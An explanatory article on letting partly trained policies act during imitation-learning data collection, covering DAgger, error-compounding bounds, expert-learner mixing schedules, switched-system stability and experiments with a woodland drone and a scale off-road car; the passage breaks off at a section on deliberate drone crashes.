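# Running partly trained policies to collect training data in safety-critical control

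## Why would anyone let an unfinished controller act during training?

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a controller to copy an expert. Engineers use it for tasks that a person can do but would struggle to write down rules for, such as steering a car or flying between trees. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, traces the field to Dean Pomerleau's work of 1989, in which a small neural network learned to steer a vehicle from pairs of camera images and a human driver's steering angles. In some later methods, engineers let the network take control before it has finished learning, see where it goes wrong, and ask the expert what the right action would have been. This is harmless in a video game, but in safety-critical control one bad action can wreck the machine or hurt someone, so engineers need a good reason to do it.

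In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) taught a 420-gram quadrotor to fly through woodland with a single cheap camera. The drone moved forward at a fixed speed and height, so it only had to learn how fast to move left or right. A policy is a rule that maps what a machine observes to the action it takes. Here it turned features of the camera image, such as edges, texture and apparent motion, into a sideways velocity. The learner is the policy in training, and it counts as partly trained until training ends. The expert was a human pilot (in other work it is an algorithm, often with better sensors than the learner will have). A state is the machine's situation at one moment, and the pilot's command for that state is its label, whether or not the drone follows it. One flight is a rollout, and the acting policy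 is the one whose commands reach the motors during a rollout.

### Learning from the expert's flights alone

Behaviour cloning is the simplest scheme. The pilot flies, a computer stores each image with the pilot's command, and a standard supervised-learning method fits a policy to the pairs. For the drone, that method was ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. The pilot is in control throughout, so collecting the data is about as safe as the pilot's own flying.

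A good pilot steers around trees early, so most of the images from the pilot's flights show a straight path with trunks off to the side. The policy fitted to this data copies the pilot imperfectly. Once it controls the drone, it eventually turns a little late and is heading for a trunk from closer than the pilot ever got. The right command is then a hard turn, but Ross and colleagues found no such turns in the pilot's data, so the policy has no example to copy.

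Distribution shift is the difference between the states in the training data and those the learner meets when it acts. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists several causes of the first small deviation: policies too simple to reproduce the expert, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, delays in the control loop, and human demonstrators who overshoot or hesitate. Feedback makes the deviation harmful. When a drone turns late, the next image changes, usually towards something less familiar, and the next command is likely to be worse. A spam filter does not have this problem, because misjudging one message does not change the next.

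More data of the same kind may not help. Bagnell describes a kart in a racing game that fell off the track three or four times a lap, even though its steering policy had nearly the same error on held-out data as on its training data. Further laps by the human driver brought no improvement, because they were nearly all alike and the learner could learn little from them about recovery. The experiment comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). In the same paper, a learner copied a near-optimal planning algorithm at *Super Mario Bros.* and kept getting stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from well back, so its data included no examples of Mario standing right up against a block.

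### How badly mistakes can add up

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a cloned policy can perform than the expert. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and the cloned policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states the *expert* visits. Then the policy's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as εT². One factor of T counts the opportunities for a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that mistake can spoil, since the training data don't constrain what the policy does afterwards.

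Let ε = 0.001 and T = 300. The drone received about ten commands a second, so this is half a minute of flight with one wrong command in a thousand. If mistakes stayed separate, as they do for a spam filter, the expected number would be εT = 0.3. The bound allows εT² = 90, out of a worst possible total of 300. Many tasks will produce fewer mistakes than this upper limit, but Ross and colleagues point to constructed problems in which the number does grow with the square of T. For one of these, a sequence-prediction task in which each prediction depends on the one before, the formula they quote gives about 37 expected mistakes at these values. Bagnell adds that T is best read as the time over which one mistake can go on doing harm, which may be much shorter than the whole task, as when a drone clears a tree and straightens up.

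Ross and Bagnell's remedies shift control gradually from the expert to the learner. In one, the learner acts for the first step only and the expert then takes over. A second policy learns from what the expert does at step two, a third learns what to do at step three after the first two policies have acted, and so on. Each policy trains on the states that its predecessors lead to, so the data include the expert's recoveries from the learner's errors. The half-minute flight would need 300 policies, which is hardly practical, but the same idea underlies the methods that followed.

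How much it helps to let the learner act during training depends on a quantity usually written u. Suppose the learner takes one wrong action in a state it has reached, and the expert acts from then on. This adds at most u to the total cost, compared with the expert acting all along from that state. If a policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states it reaches itself, its expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most uεT. The proof swaps the expert for the learner one step at a time, making T swaps. A swap changes the cost only when the two would act differently, which happens with probability ε on average, and then it adds at most u.

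With the same numbers, the bound is 0.3u. If the pilot can correct any single bad command within a few steps, u might be 5, which gives a bound of 1.5 instead of 90. But u can also grow with T. Suppose the learner gets so close to a trunk that one more wrong command makes a collision certain, whatever the pilot does, and suppose a wrecked drone adds 1 to the loss for every remaining step. Early in the flight, u is then close to 300, and the bound is about 90 again. Since u is the largest such loss over all the states the learner can reach, one unrecoverable situation is enough to spoil the bound. This is a problem for safety-critical control, because the guarantee is strongest when mistakes do little damage.

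Defining the cost as disagreement with the expert keeps u at 1 or below. The bound then limits the expected number of wrong commands to 0.3, but one of them could still cause the crash.

Comparing 90 with 0.3u makes the second figure look somewhat better than it is, because the two error rates are measured on different states. In εT², ε is the error rate on the expert's states, which are tidy and repetitive. In uεT, it is the error rate on the states the learner itself reaches. A learner with an error rate of 0.001 on the expert's states might manage only 0.01 on its own, which would raise the second figure to 3u.

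### DAgger step by step

Ross and colleagues replaced the chain of 300 policies with a single policy that they retrain again and again. Their algorithm is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. For the drone it runs like this:

1. The pilot flies, the computer stores images and commands, and a first policy comes out of the data exactly as in behaviour cloning.
2. The current policy flies. It may fly alone, or the acting policy may be a mixture that takes the expert's action with probability β and the learner's otherwise. Setting β = 0 is pure execution.
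3. The pilot gives the correct command for every state on that flight. In pure execution the computer records these commands and the drone ignores them.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the learner trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the policy that performs best in validation is the result.

Step 3 adds examples of recovery to the data. When the drone heads for a trunk, the pilot pushes the joystick hard over, and the computer stores that turn with the image of the trunk dead ahead. Keeping the old data at step 4 keeps the learner from getting worse at ordinary flight while it learns to handle emergencies.

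Giving labels this way was harder than flying. The pilot could not see the drone respond to the joystick and tended to turn too far, and a learner that copies exaggerated turns soon flies worse. The drone team added a line on the screen to show roughly where the current command would have taken the drone. They also let the pilot label the video afterwards, at a third of its real speed.

DAgger guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the resulting policies has an expected cost within uTε_N + O(1) of the expert's. The term ε_N is the error of the single policy that, in hindsight, best fits the states from all N rounds, and O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. The 0.3u worked out above is therefore only one term of the bound, and for small u the constant may well be larger. If no policy available to the learner can match the expert on those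 states, ε_N is large and the bound is loose however many rounds are run.

The learning method must also have "no regret", which means that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Bagnell notes that formal results of this kind exist only for fairly simple learners, such as linear predictors and kernel machines, although DAgger seems to work well with others too. The basic theorem also assumes unlimited rollouts in every round. With only a few per round, the number of rounds in the theorem grows as u²T², which is about 90,000 for u = 1 and T = 300, ignoring constant factors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, therefore treats the bounds as dependent on these assumptions, not as a guarantee of performance with finite data. In practice, far fewer rounds have been enough. The kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds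 of one lap each, and the drone team ran three rounds.

### Who acts and who labels

Behaviour cloning and DAgger can use the same expert and the same kind of label, but they differ in which policy controls the system during data collection. *PLATO* (Kahn, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) makes this distinction explicit by listing, for each scheme, which policy acts and which one labels. Its own method keeps a planning algorithm in control throughout training.

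| Scheme | Who acts | Who labels | States in the data | Risk to the machine during collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The expert | The expert, whose executed action is the label | The expert's | That of ordinary expert operation |
| DAgger with a mixture (β between 0 and 1) | The expert with probability β, otherwise the learner | The expert, at every state | Those the two reach together | The learner's mistakes, with some expert actions in between |
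| DAgger with pure execution (β = 0) | The learner | The expert, at every state | The learner's | The learner's mistakes in full |

Most uses of DAgger start with a round of behaviour cloning, and the other two rows describe the rounds after it. Pure execution is in current use, for example in *VLX-Go* (2026), a system that trains robots to follow a target. The learner's command drives the robot at every step, and the automated expert's command is used only as the label.

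Who acts and who labels are separate choices, so an experiment can change one and hold the other fixed. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, using a robot arm that pushes objects aside to reach a target while its own body blocks the camera. The expert was a policy with access to the true position of every object. In the first condition the expert both acted and labelled, and in the second the learner also acted and the same expert labelled the states it reached. Both conditions had 26,373 labels. The learner succeeded in 66.7% of simulated test scenes after the first and 87.8% after the second, so more or better labels are unlikely to explain the 21-point gain. For flight, *Approximate Imitation Learning for Event-based Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments* (2026) reports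 a less controlled comparison in a simulated forest, in which a policy trained on its own rollouts had a success rate 0.3 higher than behaviour cloning. Both teams collected the learner's rollouts in simulation, where mistakes cause no physical damage.

### Where the classical argument is too strong

The εT² bound comes from one way of analysing behaviour cloning, and later theory has narrowed where it applies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which rises as the policy gives less probability to the expert's action. They assume a deterministic expert, a single policy for every step, and a learner that can represent the expert exactly. The performance gap between the learner and the expert then grows only in proportion to T, which had previously seemed to require something like DAgger. They also prove that, without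 further assumptions, no interactive method can do better when methods are compared by the number of labelled trajectories.

In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) count labelled states rather than fully labelled rollouts, because an expert does much less work labelling one state than a whole rollout. Per labelled state, a variant of DAgger that asks for one label at a time provably beats behaviour cloning if the expert can easily recover from mistakes (a small u) and a label on request takes little more effort than one from an ordinary demonstration. In simulation, it matched or beat cloning on several control tasks with half the labels. However, neither way of counting includes crashes. Taking one label from each rollout repeatedly puts the learner in control for very little data, and on a real drone the risk of crashes could outweigh the savings in labelling.

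*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts the cases by what the learner can represent and which states the expert visits. If the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, the paper recommends collecting more ordinary demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues found that the benchmarks in recent papers were all of this easy kind. If the learner can't represent the policy exactly, but the expert occasionally visits every state the learner will reach, a simulator and the recorded demonstrations are enough to correct for the shift between the expert's states and the learner's. If the expert never visits some of those states, the worst case requires asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches.

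The woodland drone looks like this last case. Its policy was a linear function of image features, which can hardly reproduce a human pilot, and the pilot never came close enough to a trunk to need a hard turn. Human pilots are also inconsistent. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that with a noisy expert, any method limited to recorded demonstrations can, in the worst case, do exponentially worse as the task gets longer. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives a comparable result for continuous control with simple experts. The argument for collecting data on the learner's own states still seems strong for this kind of machine, though weaker than the bare comparison of 90 with 0.3u suggests.

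### The useful states and the dangerous ones

Behaviour cloning lacks data on the states between a small mistake and a crash. *Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026) describes good coverage as near-failure states paired with actions that recover from them. For the drone, these are images of a tree trunk close and straight ahead, each labelled with a hard turn.

To collect data on the states a partly trained policy reaches by running that policy alone, someone has to let the drone fly at a tree trunk before the policy has learned to turn. The pilot's correct command is only recorded as training data for the next round, so it can't prevent a crash on that flight. Kahn and colleagues object to DAgger because it has to run the learner while the learner's actions can still be unreasonable or even unsafe. In simulation, a kart that falls off the track is returned to the middle of it, but a real drone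 that hits a tree can't be reset this way.

Ross and colleagues therefore let the pilot take over the drone or force an emergency landing. They acknowledge that this limits the data. DAgger calls for labels on every situation the current policy gets into, including those that end in a collision, but they collected data only from situations within a "safe" region. They argue that DAgger's guarantee still holds as long as the learner can find a policy that stays inside that region. But each takeover ends the learner's flight just as the drone nears a tree, so the data lacks the images that would have come next, which the pilot's own flights never contained either.

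## How much safer is it to mix in the expert's actions?

A milder protection than having the pilot take over is DAgger's mixture policy, in which the expert acts for part of the time throughout the rollout. In round i, the acting policy is

π_i = β_i · expert + (1 − β_i) · learner,

where β_i usually falls from round to round.

Ross and colleagues originally suggested mixing in the expert's actions because the first few policies, trained on little data, make many mistakes and visit states that stop mattering once the policy improves. They did not suggest it for safety, but fifteen years later Santana also gives safety in the early rounds as a reason.

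### Three readings of one formula

The formula looks like a weighted average, and papers don't always make clear whether it is one. Blukis, Brukhim and colleagues (2018), in *Following High-level Navigation Instructions on a Simulated Quadcopter with Imitation Learning*, describe a mixture that "interpolates" the expert and the learner. Their actions include a forward speed and a turning rate, so this could mean averaging two speeds or choosing between them. People use the word "mixing" for three different schemes:

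- **A coin toss at each step.** The expert wins with probability β, and the next step gets a fresh toss.
- **A coin toss for each rollout.** One toss decides who acts for the whole flight.
- **Averaging.** The machine executes β times the expert's action plus (1 − β) times the learner's. If the pilot would pass a tree on the left and the learner would pass it on the right, the average can point straight at the trunk.

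As Santana explains, DAgger chooses at random at each step whether to execute the expert's action or the learner's. This method is still in use. The open-source Python library `imitation` draws a new random number at every timestep to make the choice. RLinf's *DAgger for Embodied Policies*, the documentation for a package that trains robots in simulation, describes a similar scheme.

There are also schemes in between. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each episode into blocks of k steps and randomly picks the expert or the learner to act in each block. The algorithm adjusts the expert's share along with the learner to raise the mixture's reward, rather than following a fixed schedule.

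### How β falls from round to round

The simplest schedule sets β to 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards, so one round of behaviour cloning is followed by rounds that run only the learned policy. Linear decay lowers β by the same amount each round, and the default in the imitation library takes it from 1 to 0 over 15 rounds. Geometric decay multiplies β by a fixed factor each round. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, used a factor of 0.63, which brings β down to about 0.01 after ten rounds. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, started β at 0.85 for a driving task and multiplied it by 0.85 after each round.

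DAgger's guarantee requires the average of β over all rounds so far to tend to 0. Geometric decay and the 1-then-0 schedule both meet this condition. Linear decay meets it if β reaches 0 at a fixed round. If the engineer stretches the decline over all the planned rounds, the average over the whole run is one half, however many rounds are planned.

Some current systems don't meet the condition. RLinf's default keeps β at or above 0.05. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), which trains language models to carry out multi-step tasks, lowers β from 1 to 0.6 over three rounds and keeps it there. The theorem doesn't cover these schedules, but training can still work. RLinf lists a simulated manipulation task on which the learner's success rate rose from 60% to 93%, compared with 95% for its expert.

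Ross and colleagues compared schedules on *Super Mario Bros.*, where a stage is about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. After 20 rounds, the learner travelled 3,030 units on average when β was halved each round, and 2,980 when β was 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. Halving was the best of nine decay factors they tried, so a difference of 50 units is weak evidence that it is better. They suggest that a few expert actions free Mario when he is stuck, which makes the data more varied. When β was multiplied by 0.9 each round, the expert still took about one action in seven in the last round, and learning was much slower.

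### What the coin toss does when the learner is unstable

A machine with one variable shows how much protection mixing gives. Let x be the deviation from the intended path and x′ the deviation one step later, with

x′ = 1.2x + u.

Here u is the steering command, not the u in the earlier bounds. Without steering, the deviation x grows by 20% a step. The expert steers with u = −0.7x, which reduces the deviation to 0.5x after one step. The partly trained learner steers slightly the wrong way, with u = 0.1x, which increases it to 1.3x.

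When each step's actor is chosen at random, with probability β of choosing the expert, the deviation is multiplied by 0.5 if the expert acts and by 1.3 if the learner does. Over a long run, its logarithm changes on average by β ln 0.5 + (1 − β) ln 1.3 per step, which is negative when β is above about 0.27. The deviation therefore shrinks in a typical run even if the learner takes nearly three quarters of the actions, because one expert step undoes more than two and a half learner steps.

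Each step, however, multiplies the mean square of the deviation by 0.25β + 1.69(1 − β), so the mean square shrinks only when β is above about 0.48. *Mean Square Stability for Stochastic Jump Linear Systems via Optimal Transport* (2014) gives the exact condition for the mean square to shrink toward zero in machines with any number of variables. With one variable, the condition is that the factor above is less than 1.

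When β is between 0.27 and 0.48, deviations shrink in typical runs, but rare large deviations dominate the mean square. At β = 0.4, a typical deviation after 50 steps is about 1/400 of its starting size, while the root mean square is about 15 times the starting size. An engineer who watched only a few rollouts would probably see only deviations that shrink.

The excursions come from long stretches in which every toss selects the learner. Nine learner steps in a row multiply a deviation by 1.3⁹, or about 10.6. At β = 0.5, the chance that a given sequence of ten steps is an expert step followed by nine learner steps is 1 in 1,024, so about one such stretch should occur every 1,000 steps. At the woodland drone's ten commands a second, that is about one every 100 seconds.

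Gusts and sensor errors also disturb a real machine, so there is always some deviation to multiply. Suppose each step adds an independent random disturbance with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the expert alone, the standard deviation of x settles at 1.15. It settles at 1.28 when β = 0.9, 2.4 when β = 0.6 and 5.8 when β = 0.5. When β is below 0.48, the standard deviation grows without limit. Mixing in a few learner actions adds little danger here, but the danger rises steeply as β approaches 0.48.

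The type of mixing matters as much as the value of β:

| Scheme | A typical run shrinks if | The mean square shrinks if |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss at each step | β > 0.27 | β > 0.48 |
| Coin toss every five steps | β > 0.27 | β > 0.93 |
| Coin toss for each rollout | The expert wins the toss | β = 1 |
| Averaging the two actions | β > 0.375 | β > 0.375 |

Longer blocks are worse because they guarantee long stretches of learner control. Averaging is safer in this example for any β above 0.375, because every step then shrinks the deviation.

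All these thresholds depend on the learner. If it multiplied deviations by 1.5 instead of 1.3, the mean-square threshold for a toss at each step would rise from 0.48 to 0.625. A schedule that lowers β therefore assumes that the learner will improve fast enough to make up for the expert acting less often. With Menda and colleagues' factor of 0.63, β is about 0.40 in the third round and 0.16 in the fifth. To keep the mean square shrinking, the learner's multiplier would have to be below 1.22 by the third round and 1.07 by the fifth.

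Kelly and colleagues see no clear way to choose β, the weight given to the expert's actions, in advance, and tuning it on a real drone or car is expensive and itself affects safety. In simulated flights by Kahn and colleagues, crashes became frequent once β dropped.

### Why the guarantee needs β close to zero

DAgger's guarantee is for the learner acting alone, but the data is collected by the mixture of learner and expert. The proof therefore has to bound the distance between the state distributions that the learner and the mixture produce. This distance is the sum, over all states, of the absolute difference in probability, so it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no state in common.

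Consider a rollout of T steps:

1. The probability that the learner wins every toss is (1 − β)^T. In that case the states are distributed exactly as if the learner were acting alone.
2. In all other rollouts the expert acts at least once, and the proof assumes nothing about the states that follow. They may be as far as 2 from the learner's.
3. The distance between the mixture's distribution and the learner's is therefore at most 2(1 − (1 − β)^T).
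4. Since (1 − β)^T is at least 1 − Tβ, the distance is at most 2Tβ.

No distance can exceed 2, so the bound 2Tβ is informative only when β is below 1/T. For a half-minute flight of 300 commands, that means β below 0.0033, or an average of less than one expert action per flight. The expression in step 3 is slightly tighter, but at β = 0.01 it gives 1.9, close to the maximum of 2.

The scalar machine needs β above 0.48 to keep its mean square under control, which is more than 140 times this limit. The guarantee requires a small β, even though a larger one makes data collection safer.

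Every round with β above 1/T also adds to the error term in DAgger's guarantee. Ross and colleagues bound the addition by 2ℓ/N times a sum, where ℓ is the largest possible loss on one step and N is the number of rounds. The sum includes 1 for each round with β above 1/T and Tβ for each later round. At T = 300, the sum is 1 for the 1-then-0 schedule, about 10 if β halves each round, and about 64 if β is multiplied by 0.9 each round. Reducing the addition to a tenth of ℓ takes 20, about 200 and about 1,300 rounds respectively.

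These figures are worst cases because step 2 does not account for how similar the two policies are. A learner that already acts like the expert visits nearly the same states at any β. The conflict remains when the learner is poor, which is when protection matters most. At β = 0.8, the scalar machine would take the nine learner steps in a row that produce a tenfold deviation only about once in 2.4 million steps, or 68 hours at ten commands a second. The learner acting alone reaches that deviation in under a second. Data from the mixture would contain almost no examples of how to recover from it.

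### How switching can destabilise two stable controllers

The learner in the scalar example was unstable on its own. Kelly and colleagues point out that switching can also destabilise a machine that either policy would keep stable by itself. This can happen with two variables, but not with one variable and a linear model, where the product of two multipliers between 0 and 1 is always below 1.

Benaïm, Le Borgne and colleagues (2012), in *On the stability of planar randomly switched systems*, study a pair of controllers of this kind. With one choice of their constant, the deviations x and y change at these rates:

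- Controller A: x changes at the rate −x + 4y, and y at the rate −y.
- Controller B: x changes at the rate −x, and y at the rate 4x − y.

As matrices, these are A = [−1, 4; 0, −1] and B = [−1, 0; 4, −1], where semicolons separate rows. Both eigenvalues of each matrix are −1, so under either controller alone every deviation decays to zero. But first, A turns a deviation in y into a larger one in x, and B does the same from x to y.

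Suppose A and B take turns, each for half a unit of time. A turns a deviation (x, y) into 0.61 · (x + 2y, y), and B turns it into 0.61 · (x, 2x + y). Starting from (1, 1), A gives about (1.82, 0.61) and B then gives (1.10, 2.58). After another turn each, the deviation is (2.30, 5.55). It continues to slightly more than double every cycle, because each controller's turn ends before its decay outweighs the growth it causes.

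Benaïm and colleagues prove that random switching has the same effect. The deviation dies out if control switches rarely, but grows without limit with probability 1 if control switches often enough. Averaging doesn't help either, since the average of the two matrices has eigenvalues 1 and −3, and the deviation grows whenever x and y start out equal.

Suppose B changes y at the rate −4x − y instead of 4x − y. Every weighted average of the two controllers is then stable, as *Some simple but challenging Markov processes* (2014) shows for a pair of the same form. If A and B take turns, however, stability still depends on the length of the turns. The deviation shrinks by about 18% per cycle with turns of 0.1 units and by about 65% with turns of 3 units, but it grows by about 50% with turns of 0.75 units.

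Lawley, Mattingly and Reed (2013), in *Sensitivity to switching rates in stochastically switched ODEs*, prove that a randomly switched system can also be stable when switching is slow or fast but unstable in between, provided the decay is weak enough compared with the cross term. A test at one switching rate therefore doesn't show that another rate is safe. The paper also gives an example of two systems that are unstable on their own but stable when control alternates quickly between them.

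Switching between the two controllers won't cause instability at any rate if they have a common Lyapunov function, a single measure of deviation that both always reduce. *Feedback rectifiable pairs and stabilization of switched linear systems* (2023) notes that a switched linear system is stable under arbitrary switching if and only if such a function exists. Finding one for a neural network would require a model of the machine, and engineers would have to repeat the check after every round of training.

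The examples above are constructed to fail, so they don't show how often switching destabilises real machines. A learner close enough to a stable expert will also reduce the expert's Lyapunov function, so the risk should be greatest in the early rounds.

### The coin toss ignores how dangerous the state is

Even if switching causes no instability, the coin toss uses the same β in open air as in front of a tree. Menda and colleagues point out that it executes the learner's action with probability 1 − β even when that action is highly unsafe. They argue that the tolerable difference between the learner's action and the expert's shrinks as the machine gets closer to an unsafe state. In their simulations of a running robot, mixing by coin toss earned less reward during data collection than the expert acting alone.

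Suppose the drone is one second from a trunk, with ten commands left, and any wrong command would cause a crash. At β = 0.8, the chance that the learner gives at least one of the ten commands is 89%. At β = 0.95, it is still 40%. Reducing it to 1% would require a β of about 0.999. In open air, where the learner could safely fly for minutes, the same β would let it give only about one command in a thousand.

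Kelly and colleagues doubt that every task has a value of β that is both safe enough during training and good enough for learning, even setting aside the trouble human drivers have with shared control. If β is high enough to keep the drone from hitting a tree trunk, the data will be almost the same as if the pilot had flown alone.

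## What happened when unfinished policies controlled real drones and vehicles?

A small car can usually just stop when something is about to go wrong. In *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026) let a policy learn to race on a real model car while an operator held down a drive button. If the operator released the button, the policy lost control of the car, and a car without commands soon rolls to a halt.

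A drone in the air has no safe stop button. Cutting the motors makes it fall, and even hovering requires a controller to keep adjusting the rotors. Height also means that small errors can lead to hard impacts. In *Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards*, Wei, Ragbir and colleagues (2025) flew a 1.8 kg drone between rows of trees at 0.6 metres a second, 1.6 to 2 metres above the ground. Hitting a branch at that speed involves about 0.3 joules. If the drone then falls from 1.8 metres, it hits the ground at about 6 metres a second with 32 joules, roughly a hundred times as much. Flying slowly doesn't soften the fall, because nearly all of that energy comes from the drone's height.

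Restarting after a crash is also harder for a drone than for a car. A car that has left the track is usually still on its wheels, but a quadrotor may end up lying on the ground at any angle, as Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy that gets a drone from any such position back to a hover, using rotors that can push in either direction. With this policy, nobody has to walk over and reset the drone, but a broken propeller still needs repair. Batteries also limit the number of attempts. The orchard drone could fly for 13 minutes on a charge.

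Small aircraft also can't carry heavy sensors. Ross and colleagues ruled out radar and laser range finders for their woodland drone because of their weight. The drone had a forward camera with 320 by 240 pixels and a 93-degree field of view, a second camera facing down, an ultrasonic altimeter and motion sensors.

That drone was less dangerous than this suggests because it was light and slow, and it was on a thin tether when it flew outdoors. The learner also didn't control the rotors directly. It set a sideways velocity, and the drone's built-in stabiliser tilted the drone to match and kept it stable. A bad command could steer the drone into a tree but was unlikely to flip it over.

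### The woodland drone

Ross and colleagues first tested the drone indoors among artificial trees, using motion-capture cameras to track it and keep it pointed at its goal. It flew at 0.35 metres a second through 11 fixed layouts, one with no obstacles, three with one and seven with two. After the pilot's first round, they used pure execution, with the learner's policy flying the drone. In one layout, the policies from the first two rounds both failed to avoid an obstacle, and the third got past both trees. After three rounds, the pilot didn't have to intervene in any of the 11 layouts. These were also the training layouts, so the result shows that the learner could master them but doesn't show whether it could handle new ones.

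The team then trained and tested separate policies at two outdoor sites.

| | Park | Dense woodland |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | About one per 12 × 12 m | About one per 3 × 3 m |
| Forward speed | About 1 m/s | About 1.5 m/s |
| Training flight over three rounds | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Further test flight | 800 m | 400 m |
| Learner's average distance per failure | About 50 m | About 40 m |
| The same, leaving out foliage and trees outside the camera's view | About 120 m | About 120 m |
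| Pilot's own flights | Over 220 m, avoiding every tree | About 80 m per failure |

At these speeds, the fully trained policy failed about every 50 seconds in the park and every 27 seconds in the woodland. The woodland flights used a newer model of the drone with a sharper camera, which may be why performance fell so little among denser trees. The pilot who taught the policy also hit thin branches often in the woodland, so the policy flew about half as far per failure as the pilot there, compared with less than a quarter as far in the park.

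In the woodland, the second policy was slightly worse than the first and failed to avoid more trees, both thin and large. A safety plan that gives the learner more freedom each round depends on steady improvement, but here an extra round of data made the next flights riskier.

Because the pilot's takeovers kept the last moments before a crash out of the data, DAgger's guarantee holds only if the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe region. The third policy apparently did so indoors. The learner probably couldn't find such a policy outdoors, in which case the guarantee doesn't cover those flights, however good the labels are. About 29% of failures in the park involved trees outside the camera's view. Typically the drone swerved around one tree, saw another, and swerved back into the side of the first. Ross and colleagues consider this unavoidable for a controller that reacts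 only to what it currently sees.

Labelling from slowed-down video ruled out a mixture policy, which needs the expert's command at the moment the drone has to act. With a replay, the expert gives that command only after the flight. The learner therefore has to fly alone (β = 0), and the takeover is the only protection. Live labelling would make mixing possible, but the expert's live commands were late and exaggerated, and the drone would have executed some of them. The replay was meant to correct these errors. The conflict between mixing and accurate labels gets worse with speed, because Ross and colleagues recommend slower replays for faster flights.

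### A fast car with an algorithm as its expert

An algorithm can label every state in real time, which removes this obstacle to mixing. *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) used model-predictive control (MPC) as the expert. MPC plans a short trajectory with a model of the machine, executes the first action and plans again. Here it planned two seconds ahead, using satellite positioning and motion sensors that cost more than $6,000. The learner, a neural network, had to produce the same steering and throttle commands from a camera and wheel-speed sensors costing less than $500.

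The car was a one-fifth-scale off-road model, a metre long and weighing 22 kg. Its target speed was 7.5 metres a second on an oval dirt track about 3 metres wide. At that speed it had about 600 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 0.2 for the 420-gram drone at 1 metre a second. Pan and colleagues warn that a single poor decision could require weeks of repairs. They lined the track with soft plastic tubes and kept a remote stop button at hand.

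In each of three rounds, the car drove one rollout under a mixture policy that chose between the expert's and the learner's actions. The probability of choosing the expert's action was 60% in the first round, 36% in the second and 21% in the third. The controller issued 50 commands a second, so a one-minute run had 3,000 steps. If the policy chose independently at each step, the longest stretch of learner commands in such a run would typically be about 8 steps in the first round and 27 in the third. So even in the last round, the learner rarely drove alone for much more than half a second, or about 3 metres at the car's usual speed.

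For comparison, the team trained other policies on equal amounts of data from the expert's driving alone. The team tested each policy in three attempts at a one-minute drive. The table gives the average share of the minute that the car completed and its average speed.

| Training examples | Data from the expert alone | Data including the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100%, at 5.0 m/s | – |
| 6,000 | 51%, at 6.0 m/s | 100%, at 6.0 m/s |
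| 9,000 | 53%, at 5.8 m/s | 100%, at 5.9 m/s |
| 12,000 | 69%, at 6.0 m/s | 100%, at 6.1 m/s |

The 3,000-example policy finished because it drove slowly. At the expert's speed of about 6 metres a second, all nine runs with mixture-trained policies finished, while the policies trained on expert data alone covered between half and two thirds of the distance in time. One of these expert-only policies crashed at a part of the track boundary that the expert had seldom approached. The samples are small, but the difference is large and appears at all three data sizes. Surprisingly little learner control was enough. The average β over the three rounds was 0.39, far above the 1/T = 0.0003 needed for DAgger's worst-case bound to be meaningful.

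Keeping the learner from controlling the vehicle during data collection only postponed crashes to the first tests here. A fair comparison of risk would therefore have to count crashes in both phases, but Pan and colleagues report completion rates in testing and not the number of crashes or emergency stops during collection. They do mention that crashes during the experiments shifted the track boundaries, which changed the task from one experiment to the next.

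The team stopped rollouts that were about to crash and left them out of the data, keeping only runs in which the mixture had stayed out of serious trouble. This seems to have excluded more than in the woodland drone's case, where the data included the learner's flight up to the edge of the safe region. The learner trained on the remaining runs still did well, perhaps because on a narrow track at 6 metres a second even half a second of slightly wrong steering produces useful recoveries.

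Pan and colleagues doubt that the same procedure would work with a human expert. An off-road driver relies on feeling how the car responds, and a single video frame doesn't show how it is sliding. They argue that labels given frame by frame could be inconsistent enough to cancel the advantage of visiting the learner's states. Slow sideways corrections around trees, as in the drone experiment, are probably easier to label this way.

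### Crashing on purpose

In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) built a drone to crash, because pilots' demonstrations contain almost no collisions and slow expert labeling keeps datasets small. The drone crashed 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments during 40 hours of flight.

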